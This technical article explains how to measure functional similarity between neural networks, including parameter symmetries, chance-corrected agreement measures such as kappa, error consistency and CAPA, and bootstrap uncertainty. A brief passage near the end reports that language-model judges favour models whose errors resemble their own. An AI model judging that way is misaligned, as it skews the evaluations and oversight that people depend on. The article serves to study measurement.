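# Functional similarity between neural networks: how it is measured, what it explains and where it fails

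## What it means for two networks to compute the same thing

Functional similarity is the degree to which two neural networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of what they look like inside. Engineers measure it to check whether a compressed network still behaves like the original, or whether an update has changed a model's answers. Researchers also use it to find out how much of what a network learns depends on chance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many measures developed for these uses. All of them require first deciding which inputs to test and how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

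### Layers, activations and predictions

A neural network is a chain of simpler functions, its layers. For a network $f$ with $L$ layers,

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)},$$

which means that the input goes into layer 1, the result goes into layer 2, and so on to the output. Each layer consists of units, also known as neurons. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A very common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that a layer's units produce for a given input are the activations of that layer. Layers before the last one are hidden layers. People often say "the weights" and mean the weights and biases together.

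The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, usually as a probability. These probabilities are the network's soft predictions, and the class with the highest probability is its hard prediction. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.98, they make the same hard prediction but very different soft predictions.

A random number generator, initialized with a number called the seed, determines a network's starting weights and the order of the labelled examples in its training data. The training algorithm processes these examples in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error. Two training runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different weights.

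Test data are labelled examples that the training algorithm never uses. Researchers use them to estimate how a network will do on new inputs from the same source, and usually to compare two networks as well. Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly, so two of them may agree on every training label regardless of what else they have learned.

### One function, many weights

Different weights need not mean different functions, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows why. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden ReLU units, A and B, and one output $y$:

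$$A = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 1), \qquad B = \max(0,\; 3x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2A - 3B + 1.$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, A is 4 and B is 1, so the output is $8 - 3 + 1 = 6$.

We can now swap the two hidden units by putting B's weights in the first row of the weight table and A's in the second, and swapping their outgoing weights to match. The output is $-3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 4 + 1$, which is still 6 because only the order of the terms has changed.

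We can also leave the order alone and double A's incoming weights and bias, while halving its outgoing weight from 2 to 1. A becomes $\max(0, 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 2)$, which is 8 for the same input, and the output is again $8 - 3 + 1 = 6$. This works for every input because $\max(0, ct) = c\max(0, t)$ whenever $c$ is positive. It would fail for a negative factor or for many other nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, which do not scale in this way, whereas reordering works for any nonlinear function.

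Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write both changes in matrix form. If a hidden layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, and the next layer has weights $W'$, then the replacement

$$W \to DPW, \qquad b \to DPb, \qquad W' \to W'P^{-1}D^{-1}$$

leaves the function alone for every permutation matrix $P$ and every diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. A layer of $d$ units therefore has $d!$ orderings and $d$ scale factors that anyone may set freely. With ten units, that is already 3,628,800 orderings.

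For some ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling the units are essentially the only changes to the weights that preserve the function. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves this for at least one setting of the weights in every architecture with a single output, at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, provided no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it. If another "general" network of the same architecture computes the same function as this network on a bounded open region of inputs, it must be a reordered and rescaled copy. Almost all networks are general; the condition rules out degenerate cases, such as units that exactly cancel each other.

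The proof uses the geometry of a ReLU network's output, which is made of flat pieces that meet along folds. A fold lies where some unit switches between zero and a positive value. Units in the first layer make straight folds, while a later unit's fold can bend where it crosses the fold of a unit in an earlier layer. Phuong and Lampert constructed a network whose folds cross so often that the bends reveal which folds belong to the first layer. The position of each first-layer fold determines the incoming weights of its unit up to a scale factor. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn.

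This claim is only that such networks exist. A change that preserves the function of every network with a given architecture differs from one that happens to preserve the function of a particular network. Deng and colleagues have since proved that, for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, reordering and positive rescaling are the only universal changes that satisfy a strong smoothness condition ("quasianalyticity").

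In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) describe several further ways in which some networks' weights can change without changing the function they compute. If a unit is inactive for every input, its incoming weights can change slightly without effect. If two units in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time, the weight between them has no effect and can usually change slightly. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, the estimated probability that a network had no such extra freedom fell towards zero as the networks got deeper, and rose towards one as the input and the layers got wider together.

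In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended the existence result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width two or more, and dropped the restriction to "general" competitors. They also found weight settings with spare freedom even though no unit could be removed, so surplus units do not explain all the redundancy. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) built networks in which every pair of consecutive layers, taken alone, determines its own weights up to order and scale, but the whole network does not.

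All of these theorems concern exact equality. Phuong and Lampert suggest that the set of weights that gives *nearly* the same function may be far larger than the set that gives exactly the same one. Near-equality is what matters for trained networks, because no one expects two training runs to produce identical functions. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, trained one image classifier from three random starting points on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The three sets of weights began far apart and moved further apart, but all three networks fitted the training pictures perfectly and got about 50% of the test pictures right.

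Benjamin and colleagues take this to illustrate how many weight settings can represent a given function. That interpretation goes a little too far, because two networks that are each right half the time could be right on the same half of the pictures or on opposite halves. When Benjamin and colleagues compared the outputs directly, they found that the three runs followed nearly the same path early in training and then separated.

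### Same weights, same activations, same outputs

Two networks can have the same weights, the same activations or the same outputs, and these are different properties. If the architecture and weights are the same, so are the activations and outputs. But networks with the same outputs can have different weights and activations. In the small network above, doubling what goes into A changed its activation from 4 to 8, but the output stayed at 6. Equal activations in one layer do not guarantee equal outputs either, because the later layers may differ.

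Functional similarity compares the outputs of two networks, while representational similarity is the degree to which their internal activations have the same structure on the same inputs. Outputs are simpler to compare because each one has a fixed meaning. If the third number is the probability of "dog" in one network, it is the probability of "dog" in the other. Hidden units have no such labels, so anyone who compares activations must first decide which differences to ignore, such as the order of the units or a rotation of the whole set of activations.

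Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines small ReLU networks that solve XOR, the task of returning 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It describes each network's activations with a table of the inner products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. Some of the networks compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables, while others compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. This is possible because a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero adds nothing to the output,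 but its activations still count in the table and, with copying and rescaling, can dominate it. The networks were constructed deliberately, so they prove that two networks can be similar in function but not in activations, or the reverse, but leave open how often ordinary training produces such cases.

### Three senses of "the same function"

"The same outputs" is itself ambiguous. The strictest reading is identity on a whole set of possible inputs $\mathcal{X}$, which is how Deng and colleagues define functional equivalence:

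$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

A looser reading asks only that the outputs be close on average, when inputs $x$ come from some probability distribution $\mu$. Benjamin and colleagues use the mean squared distance

$$\|f - g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)|^2\,\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(x_i) - g(x_i)|^2.$$

The right-hand side is an estimate from $N$ sampled inputs. For the networks studied, a few hundred samples were generally enough to bring it within a few per cent of the true value.

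What most experiments report is cruder: the share of a finite test set $x_1, \dots, x_N$ on which two classifiers make the same hard prediction,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i) = \arg\max_c g_c(x_i)\big].$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to class $c$, and the bracket counts 1 when the two classes match and 0 otherwise. (Disagreement is one minus this number.)

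Identity on all inputs implies the other two, but neither of them implies identity without further assumptions. Two networks with an average distance of zero can still differ on inputs that never occur under $\mu$. Full agreement on a test set leaves open whether they agree on other inputs, and whether their soft predictions match on the test inputs. If the test inputs are independent draws from $\mu$, the observed agreement estimates the agreement over $\mu$, but not over other distributions. With 10,000 inputs and 90% agreement, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.3 percentage points.

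XOR makes the point in miniature. Here are two networks with two ReLU units each:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$
$$g(x) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ both return 0 for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so they agree on all four inputs that define the task. At $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, however, $f$ returns 0 and $g$ returns 1.

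If the inputs are spread evenly over the square between those four corners, the mean squared distance is $\tfrac16$. If any output above $\tfrac12$ counts as a "yes", the two networks give opposite answers on exactly half of the square. Agreement fell from perfect to chance level only because the inputs changed.

The choice of inputs is therefore part of the definition of functional similarity, and a similarity score is incomplete without a description of its inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on a test set may just mean that the test inputs were easy to classify. They add that out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, tend to reveal differences between networks.

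### Why compare training runs at all

If many weight settings give the same function, then much about a trained network's weights is arbitrary. The order and scale of the hidden units reflect the seed and the path of training, and carry no information about the task. Researchers can therefore train the same architecture many times, changing only the seed, and look for what the resulting networks have in common. Whatever stays the same may be something the network has learned, but it could also come from the architecture or training method, which the runs share.

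The programme raises several questions. Two accurate classifiers must agree often because both are often right, so how much do they agree beyond that? Do they still agree on inputs unlike the training data? Can the early layers of one network be joined to the late layers of another (a technique known as model stitching), and if the joined network works, what does that show the two networks share? How similar are separate training runs in practice, and why should they be similar at all? Agreement can be measured without knowing the right answers, so could it be used to estimate how often networks are wrong? Could two networks agree on almost everything while relying on different information or different procedures?

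## Comparing the predictions of two networks on the same inputs

Suppose that two image classifiers, $f$ and $g$, label the same 1,000 test pictures, which come in equal numbers from ten classes. Each network is wrong on 100 pictures. Both are wrong on 60, and on 45 of those they give the same wrong answer. The test set then falls into five groups:

| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Both right | 860 |
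| Only $f$ wrong | 40 |
| Only $g$ wrong | 40 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 45 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 15 |

The same two networks can look nearly identical under one measure and only about half as similar as they could be under another. This is because measures vary in what they count as a difference and in the baseline they compare that count with.

### Disagreement and its limits

The crudest comparison is the difference in accuracy, $|a_f - a_g|$, where $a_f$ is the share of inputs that $f$ gets right. Here it is $|0.9 - 0.9| = 0$, and it would still be 0 if $f$ and $g$ were never wrong on the same picture. A small difference is therefore very weak evidence that two networks make the same predictions, although a large one proves that they differ.

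Disagreement, which is one minus the agreement defined earlier, compares the answers one by one. For $f$ and $g$ it is

$$d = \frac{40 + 40 + 15}{1000} = 0.095.$$

Engineers often use the term "churn" for the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. Calculating it requires only the networks' answers, not correct labels or access to the inside of either network. It is also the right measure for estimating how many users will see a different answer after an update.

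One weakness of disagreement as a measure of similarity is that its possible range depends on accuracy. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that disagreement can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, $e_f + e_g$, because at least one network must be wrong wherever their answers differ. It also can't fall below $|e_f - e_g|$, because the networks must differ wherever exactly one of them is right. Two networks with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, even if they share no errors, while two networks with 60% accuracy might disagree on 10% and still share most of their errors.

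Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, ran into this problem when they asked whether networks trained from different random starting points differ more than variants sampled around a single trained network. A less accurate variant can disagree more with the original simply because its wrong answers are scattered. They therefore divided disagreement by the error rate of the variant. For our pair this error-corrected disagreement is

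$$\frac{d}{e_f} = \frac{0.095}{0.1} = 0.95.$$

The example is close to what happens in practice. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 56-layer classifier ten times on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. The runs reached 94% accuracy and disagreed on 5.7% of the test pictures, so the ratio of disagreement to error was also 0.95.

Computing the ratio requires labels, and the result depends on whose error rate goes underneath. With error rates of 5% and 10%, one choice gives twice the value of the other. Klabunde and colleagues describe a symmetric version, min-max-normalised disagreement, which places the observed value between the lowest and highest values that the error rates allow:

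$$\frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}, \qquad d_{\min} = |e_f - e_g|, \qquad d_{\max} = \min(e_f + e_g,\, 1).$$

In the example, $d_{\min} = 0$ and $d_{\max} = 0.2$, so the result is $0.095/0.2 = 0.475$. A value of 0 means that the networks disagree as little as their error rates allow. Their predictions on the test set are identical only if the error rates are also equal.

Neither correction provides a fixed value for "unrelated". Imagine two networks with the same accuracy $a$ whose errors fall on pictures independently, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other $C - 1$ classes. They disagree on a share

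$$1 - a^2 - \frac{(1-a)^2}{C-1}$$

of inputs. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, this is 18.9%, which gives an error-corrected disagreement of 1.89 and a min-max-normalised disagreement of 0.94. At 50% accuracy the same lack of relation gives 1.44 and 0.72. To compare pairs of networks at different accuracies, one needs a measure whose zero point is chance.

### Three versions of chance

Chance-corrected measures share one formula:

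$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is the fraction of the possible above-chance agreement that the two networks achieve. It is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance level and negative below that. The versions differ in their definitions of agreement and chance.

Cohen's kappa comes from research on human raters, such as two doctors who sort the same patients into diagnoses. Its observed agreement is $p_o = 1 - d = 0.905$. Its chance level is the agreement of two raters who hand out the categories at their usual frequencies without looking at the case. If $f$ picks class $c$ for $k_c$ inputs and $g$ picks it for $k'_c$, then

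$$p_e = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C} k_c\,k'_c.$$

If both networks predict each of the ten classes 100 times, $p_e$ is 0.1 and kappa is $(0.905 - 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.89$. This calculation requires no labels.

Two competent classifiers get a high kappa whether or not their errors are related, because both do far better than blind guessing. At 90% accuracy, $f$ and $g$ would have a kappa of 0.79 even if their errors were independent. Most of their kappa of 0.89 therefore reflects only that both networks are usually right.

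Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, changed the baseline. They wanted to know whether image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures as people do. Their measure, error consistency, first reduces every answer to "right" or "wrong" and then applies the kappa formula to those. The observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap is what two independent networks with the same accuracies would have:

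$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_f a_g + (1 - a_f)(1 - a_g).$$

For our pair, $c_{\text{obs}} = (860 + 60)/1000 = 0.92$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. Error consistency is therefore $(0.92 - 0.82)/0.18 \approx 0.56$.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets this number as a probability of copying. Suppose that $g$ copies $f$'s outcome, right or wrong, with probability $p_{\text{copy}}$, and otherwise is right or wrong independently at its usual rate. If the two accuracies are equal, error consistency equals $p_{\text{copy}}$. In the example, when $f$ is wrong, $g$ copies the error with probability 0.556 and errs independently in a tenth of the remaining 0.444 of cases. The total is 0.6, or 60 shared errors out of 100. The copying is only a way to interpret the number, since neither network has access to the other's answers.

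With unequal accuracies the reading breaks down. If $f$ is the network being copied, then

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \cdot \frac{2a_f(1 - a_f)}{a_f + a_g - 2a_f a_g},$$

which is the two-outcome case of a general result by Klein and colleagues. Let $f$ have 90% accuracy and let $g$ copy half of its outcomes. Error consistency is 0.5 if $g$ also has 90% accuracy, but only 0.26 if $g$ has 70%. Even if every error of $f$ were also an error of $g$, the value for accuracies of 90% and 70% could not rise above 0.41. Geirhos and colleagues described error consistency as disentangled from accuracy, and this holds only for its zero point.

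The extra factor disappears when the reference network is right on exactly half of the inputs. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several classifiers with one reference on inputs that the reference classifies correctly about half the time. If only one of the two networks makes errors, error consistency is 0, however many it makes. If neither does, the formula becomes 0/0.

Error consistency also counts any two wrong answers to the same input as agreement. If $f$ calls a picture of a frog a cat and $g$ calls it a truck, this counts the same as if both had said "cat". In our example, the value would stay at 0.56 even if the networks gave different wrong answers on all 60 inputs that both get wrong.

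Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, to correct this. They designed it for language models that answer multiple-choice questions, where Cohen's kappa has a further defect: option "A" is a different answer in every question, so how often a model picks "A" means nothing. On hard predictions, CAPA counts as agreement only identical answers, and its chance level assumes that independent networks spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options:

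$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_f a_g + \frac{(1 - a_f)(1 - a_g)}{C - 1}.$$

If the number of options $C$ varies between questions, CAPA uses the average of $1/(C-1)$ over all questions. For $f$ and $g$, the observed agreement is 0.905 and the expected agreement is $0.81 + 0.01/9 \approx 0.811$, so CAPA is about 0.50. It would be 0.26 if the two networks gave different wrong answers on all 60 inputs that both get wrong, and 0.58 if they gave the same wrong answer on each. With two classes, each input has only one wrong answer, so CAPA on hard predictions equals error consistency.

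### Why the values differ so much

The table compares $f$ and $g$ with a hypothetical pair of networks that has the same accuracies but independent errors. A higher value means less similarity in the first four rows and more similarity in the last three.

| Measure | Requires labels | $f$ and $g$ | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | no | 0.095 | 0.189 |
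| Error-corrected disagreement | yes | 0.95 | 1.89 |
| Min-max-normalised disagreement | yes | 0.475 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | no | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Error consistency | yes | 0.56 | 0 |
| CAPA, hard predictions | yes | 0.50 | 0 |

The scores differ mostly because the measures use different values for the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to this expected disagreement, which gives $1 - 0.095/0.9$ for Cohen's kappa and $1 - 0.095/0.189$ for CAPA. The two networks disagree on 95 pictures, which is about a tenth of the 900 on which two random guessers would differ and about half of the 189 on which two unrelated networks with the same accuracies would differ. Error consistency doesn't count the 15 pictures on which both networks are wrong but give different answers, so its value is $1 - 0.08/0.18$.

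So a kappa of 0.89 is compatible with a CAPA of 0.50. But a reader who sees "kappa" in a report has to check which chance level it uses, especially as Geirhos and colleagues also write $\kappa$ for error consistency.

Both accuracy-based chance levels rest on assumptions that real data violate. CAPA, for example, assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect classes. But networks confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, so two unrelated networks will give the same wrong answer more often than the formula implies. This hardly matters at 90% accuracy. Even if networks that misclassified a picture always gave the same wrong answer, the expected agreement would rise only from 0.811 to 0.82. In that case, however, two unrelated networks with 50% accuracy would have a CAPA of 0.31 instead of 0. For tasks with fixed classes, Goel and colleagues suggest replacing the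 even spread with each network's actual class frequencies.

Error consistency and CAPA also treat all inputs as equally hard. Suppose that neither network ever errs on 500 of the 1,000 pictures because they are easy, and that each network errs independently on the other 500 one time in five. The accuracies are again 90%, but the networks share about 20 errors, while the formula gives 10, and error consistency is 0.11. A small positive value may therefore arise only because the test set mixes easy and hard pictures. A later section discusses whether a large value points to a shared mechanism, which is a harder question.

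### Using the probabilities

Hard predictions discard the networks' confidence, which makes comparisons misleading near a tie. Goel and colleagues give the example of two networks whose soft predictions for the same input are [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49]. Their hard predictions differ even though their soft predictions are almost the same. With [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49], the hard predictions agree despite the large difference in confidence.

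Bhojanapalli and colleagues show when a flip of this kind can happen. A network's gap is the difference between its highest and second-highest probabilities. Two networks can pick different classes only if the absolute differences between their probabilities, summed over all classes, exceed the smaller of their two gaps. For [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49], both gaps are 0.02 and the sum is 0.04, so a tiny change is enough. If both networks have a gap of 0.9, the sum must be more than 0.9.

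There are several ways to compare the probabilities directly. Agreement probability is the chance that two networks give the same answer when each answer is a random draw from that network's own probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} f_c(x_i)\,g_c(x_i).$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the two distributions lie from their average $m = (f + g)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,m(x_i)\big) + \text{KL}\big(g(x_i)\,\|\,m(x_i)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

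It is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ with natural logarithms.

Surrogate churn, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed as a smooth version of disagreement, first divides each network's probabilities by the largest one:

$$\text{SChurn}_\alpha = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\left(\frac{f_c(x_i)}{\max_k f_k(x_i)}\right)^{\alpha} - \left(\frac{g_c(x_i)}{\max_k g_k(x_i)}\right)^{\alpha}\right|.$$

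The exponent $\alpha$ sets how closely the measure resembles ordinary disagreement. As $\alpha$ grows, every ratio below 1 shrinks toward zero, leaving only the predicted class. The usual choice is $\alpha = 1$.

For the two examples, the measures give:

| Soft predictions | Same hard prediction | Agreement probability | JSD | Surrogate churn ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49] | no | 0.4998 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
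| [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49] | yes | 0.5098 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence and surrogate churn sort the examples as one would hope, but agreement probability does not. Although it no longer jumps at the tie, it is slightly *higher* for the networks that differ greatly in confidence, because it depends on confidence as well as similarity. For example, if two networks both give [0.5, 0.5], their predictions are identical, but their sampled answers match only half the time.

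CAPA in its full form inherits this property. Its observed agreement is the agreement probability, and in its chance level the accuracy gives way to $\bar p_f$, the average probability that $f$ assigns to the correct answer:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_f\,\bar p_g + (1 - \bar p_f)(1 - \bar p_g)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{C_i - 1},$$

where $C_i$ is the number of options for input $i$. Goel and colleagues work through a case with two inputs and two options. One network gives [0.9, 0.1] and [0.8, 0.2], the other [0.7, 0.3] and [0.6, 0.4], and the right answers are the first option and then the second. All hard predictions match, so error consistency is 1. The agreement probability is 0.61, both average probabilities are 0.55, the expected agreement is 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21.

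Goel and colleagues regard the lower value as more accurate because the networks differ in confidence. But when the less confident network is compared with itself, the agreement probability is 0.55 and CAPA is only 0.09. By this measure, it is more similar to the other network than to itself. The full form of CAPA measures the similarity of sampled answers, and the result is correct for that purpose. It is a poor test of whether two networks have the same probabilities, and differences in CAPA between pairs of networks can come from differences in confidence alone.

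The average $\bar p_f$ can also differ from accuracy even when a network is perfectly calibrated, meaning that predictions with probability $p$ are right in a share $p$ of cases. Goel and colleagues write that the average approaches accuracy under perfect calibration, but this holds only if the network is also nearly certain. A calibrated network that always gives 0.7 to one of two options is right 70% of the time, but its average probability for the correct option is $0.7 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3 \cdot 0.3 = 0.58$.

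Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem with identical networks, but it doesn't correct for accuracy. Two accurate networks put most of their probability on the right answer, which lowers the divergence regardless of their errors. According to Goel and colleagues, correcting the divergence for chance while keeping its mathematical properties is an open problem.

Surrogate churn needs careful interpretation when there are many classes. In repeated trainings of a 50-layer classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 15% disagreement and 35% surrogate churn. They conclude that disagreement between runs is not just an artefact of near-ties. The conclusion is plausible, but the two percentages are not on the same scale, because surrogate churn is not a share of inputs. If one network is certain and the other is almost undecided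 among $C$ classes, surrogate churn for that input is close to $(C-1)/2$, which is 4.5 for ten classes and nearly 500 for a thousand. Values from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore hard to compare.

### More than two networks

Researchers who train a network many times usually average a measure over all pairs of runs. For CAPA, Goel and colleagues first average the observed and expected agreement over the pairs, then apply the formula once. But an average over pairs can hide how many inputs the networks disagree on in total. Suppose ten networks give the same answers, except that each differs from the others on its own separate 1% of inputs. Any two agree on 98% of inputs, but all ten agree on only 90%.

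Klabunde and colleagues list measures for this situation. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two networks in the group disagree, here 10%. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single pair disagrees, here 2%. Neither requires labels. Adding networks to a group can raise its ambiguity but never lower it, so ambiguity values are comparable only between groups of the same size.

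Rashomon capacity applies to soft predictions and to one input at a time. It is the solution of a small optimisation problem: find the single distribution $p$ that lies as close as possible to the predictions of all the networks, under the weighting $w$ of the networks that makes this hardest. For an input $x$,

$$\text{RC}(x) = 2^{\,\max_{w}\,\min_{p}\,\sum_j w_j\,\text{KL}(f^{(j)}(x)\,\|\,p)},$$

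with logarithms to base 2. One can read the result as an effective number of different predictions. It is 1 if all networks give the same probabilities and $C$ if every class has some network that is certain of it. For [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49] it is about 1.0002, whereas ambiguity would count that input as a full conflict.

### How many inputs a reliable value takes

All of these values are estimates from a finite test set, and the chance-corrected ones are noisier than they look. In our example, both networks are right on 860 of the 1,000 pictures, so we can use only the other 140 to distinguish shared errors from separate ones.

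Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in error consistency with the bootstrap. They draw $N$ inputs at random with replacement from the original $N$ and compute error consistency on the new sample. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the values as a 95% confidence interval. Each draw must keep the two networks' outcomes for an input together, because error consistency depends on how those outcomes overlap.

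They also simulated pairs of classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5, using the copying model described above. With 400 inputs the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide. A standard large-sample formula for kappa gives the same figure and shows how it depends on accuracy. For two networks of equal accuracy $a$ and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19}{a(1-a)N}}.$$

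With 1,000 inputs, the interval is about 0.12 wide at 75% accuracy, 0.18 at 90% and 0.54 at 99%. At 99% accuracy, it takes about 10,000 inputs to get an interval as narrow as 1,000 inputs give at 90%. For $f$ and $g$, the interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.47 to 0.64.

A second problem arises when a network is very accurate and the test set is small. Some samples will contain none of its errors, and error consistency is then 0 by definition, which makes the estimates too low. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 inputs, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. For networks that score above 90% on ordinary test data, this means choosing harder inputs, and the similarity score then applies to those inputs rather than to ordinary data.

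The noise has affected published rankings. Model-VS-Human, a benchmark that compares classifiers with people on distorted pictures, ranks 52 networks by their error consistency with human observers, measured in conditions of 160 to 640 pictures each. When Klein and colleagues resampled the data, every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The large gap between networks and humans remained. The order was also far from random, since on average about 94% of pairs of networks kept their original order in the resampled rankings (a Kendall's tau of 0.88). In Brain-Score, another benchmark that uses these data, any of the top ten networks except the first could have been second.

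Two networks can differ in their similarity to a reference even when their bootstrap intervals overlap. Both networks receive the same inputs, so their similarity values share part of the noise, which cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. A better test is to compute this difference in every bootstrap draw and check whether its interval contains zero.

A larger test set also doesn't account for the randomness of training. A bootstrap interval applies only to the two networks compared. Describing an architecture or a training method requires training several networks and reporting how the measure varies among them, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues did with ten runs per method.

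### When the output is free text

So far, every output has been a choice from a fixed list. A language model that writes its answer has no such list, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Before counting how often two models agree, researchers have to decide whether "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer.

For short answers, Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA based on exact matches. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two answers are the same string. Because the number of possible wrong answers is practically unlimited, the chance of an accidental match between two of them is close to zero, and that term drops out:

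$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_f\,a_g.$$

With the counts from our example, the result is $(0.905 - 0.81)/0.19 = 0.50$, almost the same as the value for ten classes. The formula assumes that two correct answers always match. If correct answers can take several forms, observed agreement falls and the networks seem less similar than they are, so one should first convert the answers to a standard form.

Soft predictions are harder to use when language models generate whole answers. A model assigns probabilities to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. There are too many possible answers to add up the agreement over all of them. One can still estimate agreement probability by sampling several answers from each model and counting how often they match, though this also depends on what counts as a match.

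Goel and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments. They selected 8,707 questions that made sense with or without answer options and gave them to the models in both forms, but computed similarity only from the multiple-choice answers. This makes similarity easier to measure, but a model may err on different questions when it has to produce the answer itself.

Error consistency is easier to apply to free text because it only requires judging each answer right or wrong. For long answers, another language model increasingly acts as the judge. Goel and colleagues found that such judges give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A similarity score based on their judgments may therefore partly reflect how similar each model is to the judge.

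## Comparing networks on inputs outside the test set

Each score in the previous section compares two networks on one test set, where most inputs may be easy, and does not measure how they compare on other inputs. For example, the two XOR networks from the first section agree on the four corners of a square but on only half of its area. To find such differences, researchers change real inputs slightly, construct inputs on which two networks disagree, or sample the whole input space. For small networks, a computer can prove a limit on the difference that holds for every input.

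### Small changes that flip a prediction

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network give a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change is often too small for people to notice. Anyone who knows the network's weights can find such a change by calculating how each pixel affects the network's error and shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this step many times and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

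An adversarial example for one network often fools others too. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use this to measure similarity. For networks $A$ and $B$, they take the set $X_{AB}$ of pictures that both classify correctly. From each picture $x$ they make one adversarial example, $x_A$, by attacking $A$ and another, $x_B$, by attacking $B$. They then give $x_A$ to $B$ and $x_B$ to $A$ and count the wrong answers:

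$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \log \max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\; \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x \in X_{AB}} \big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B) \neq y] + \mathbf{1}[B(x_A) \neq y]\big)\Big\}.$$

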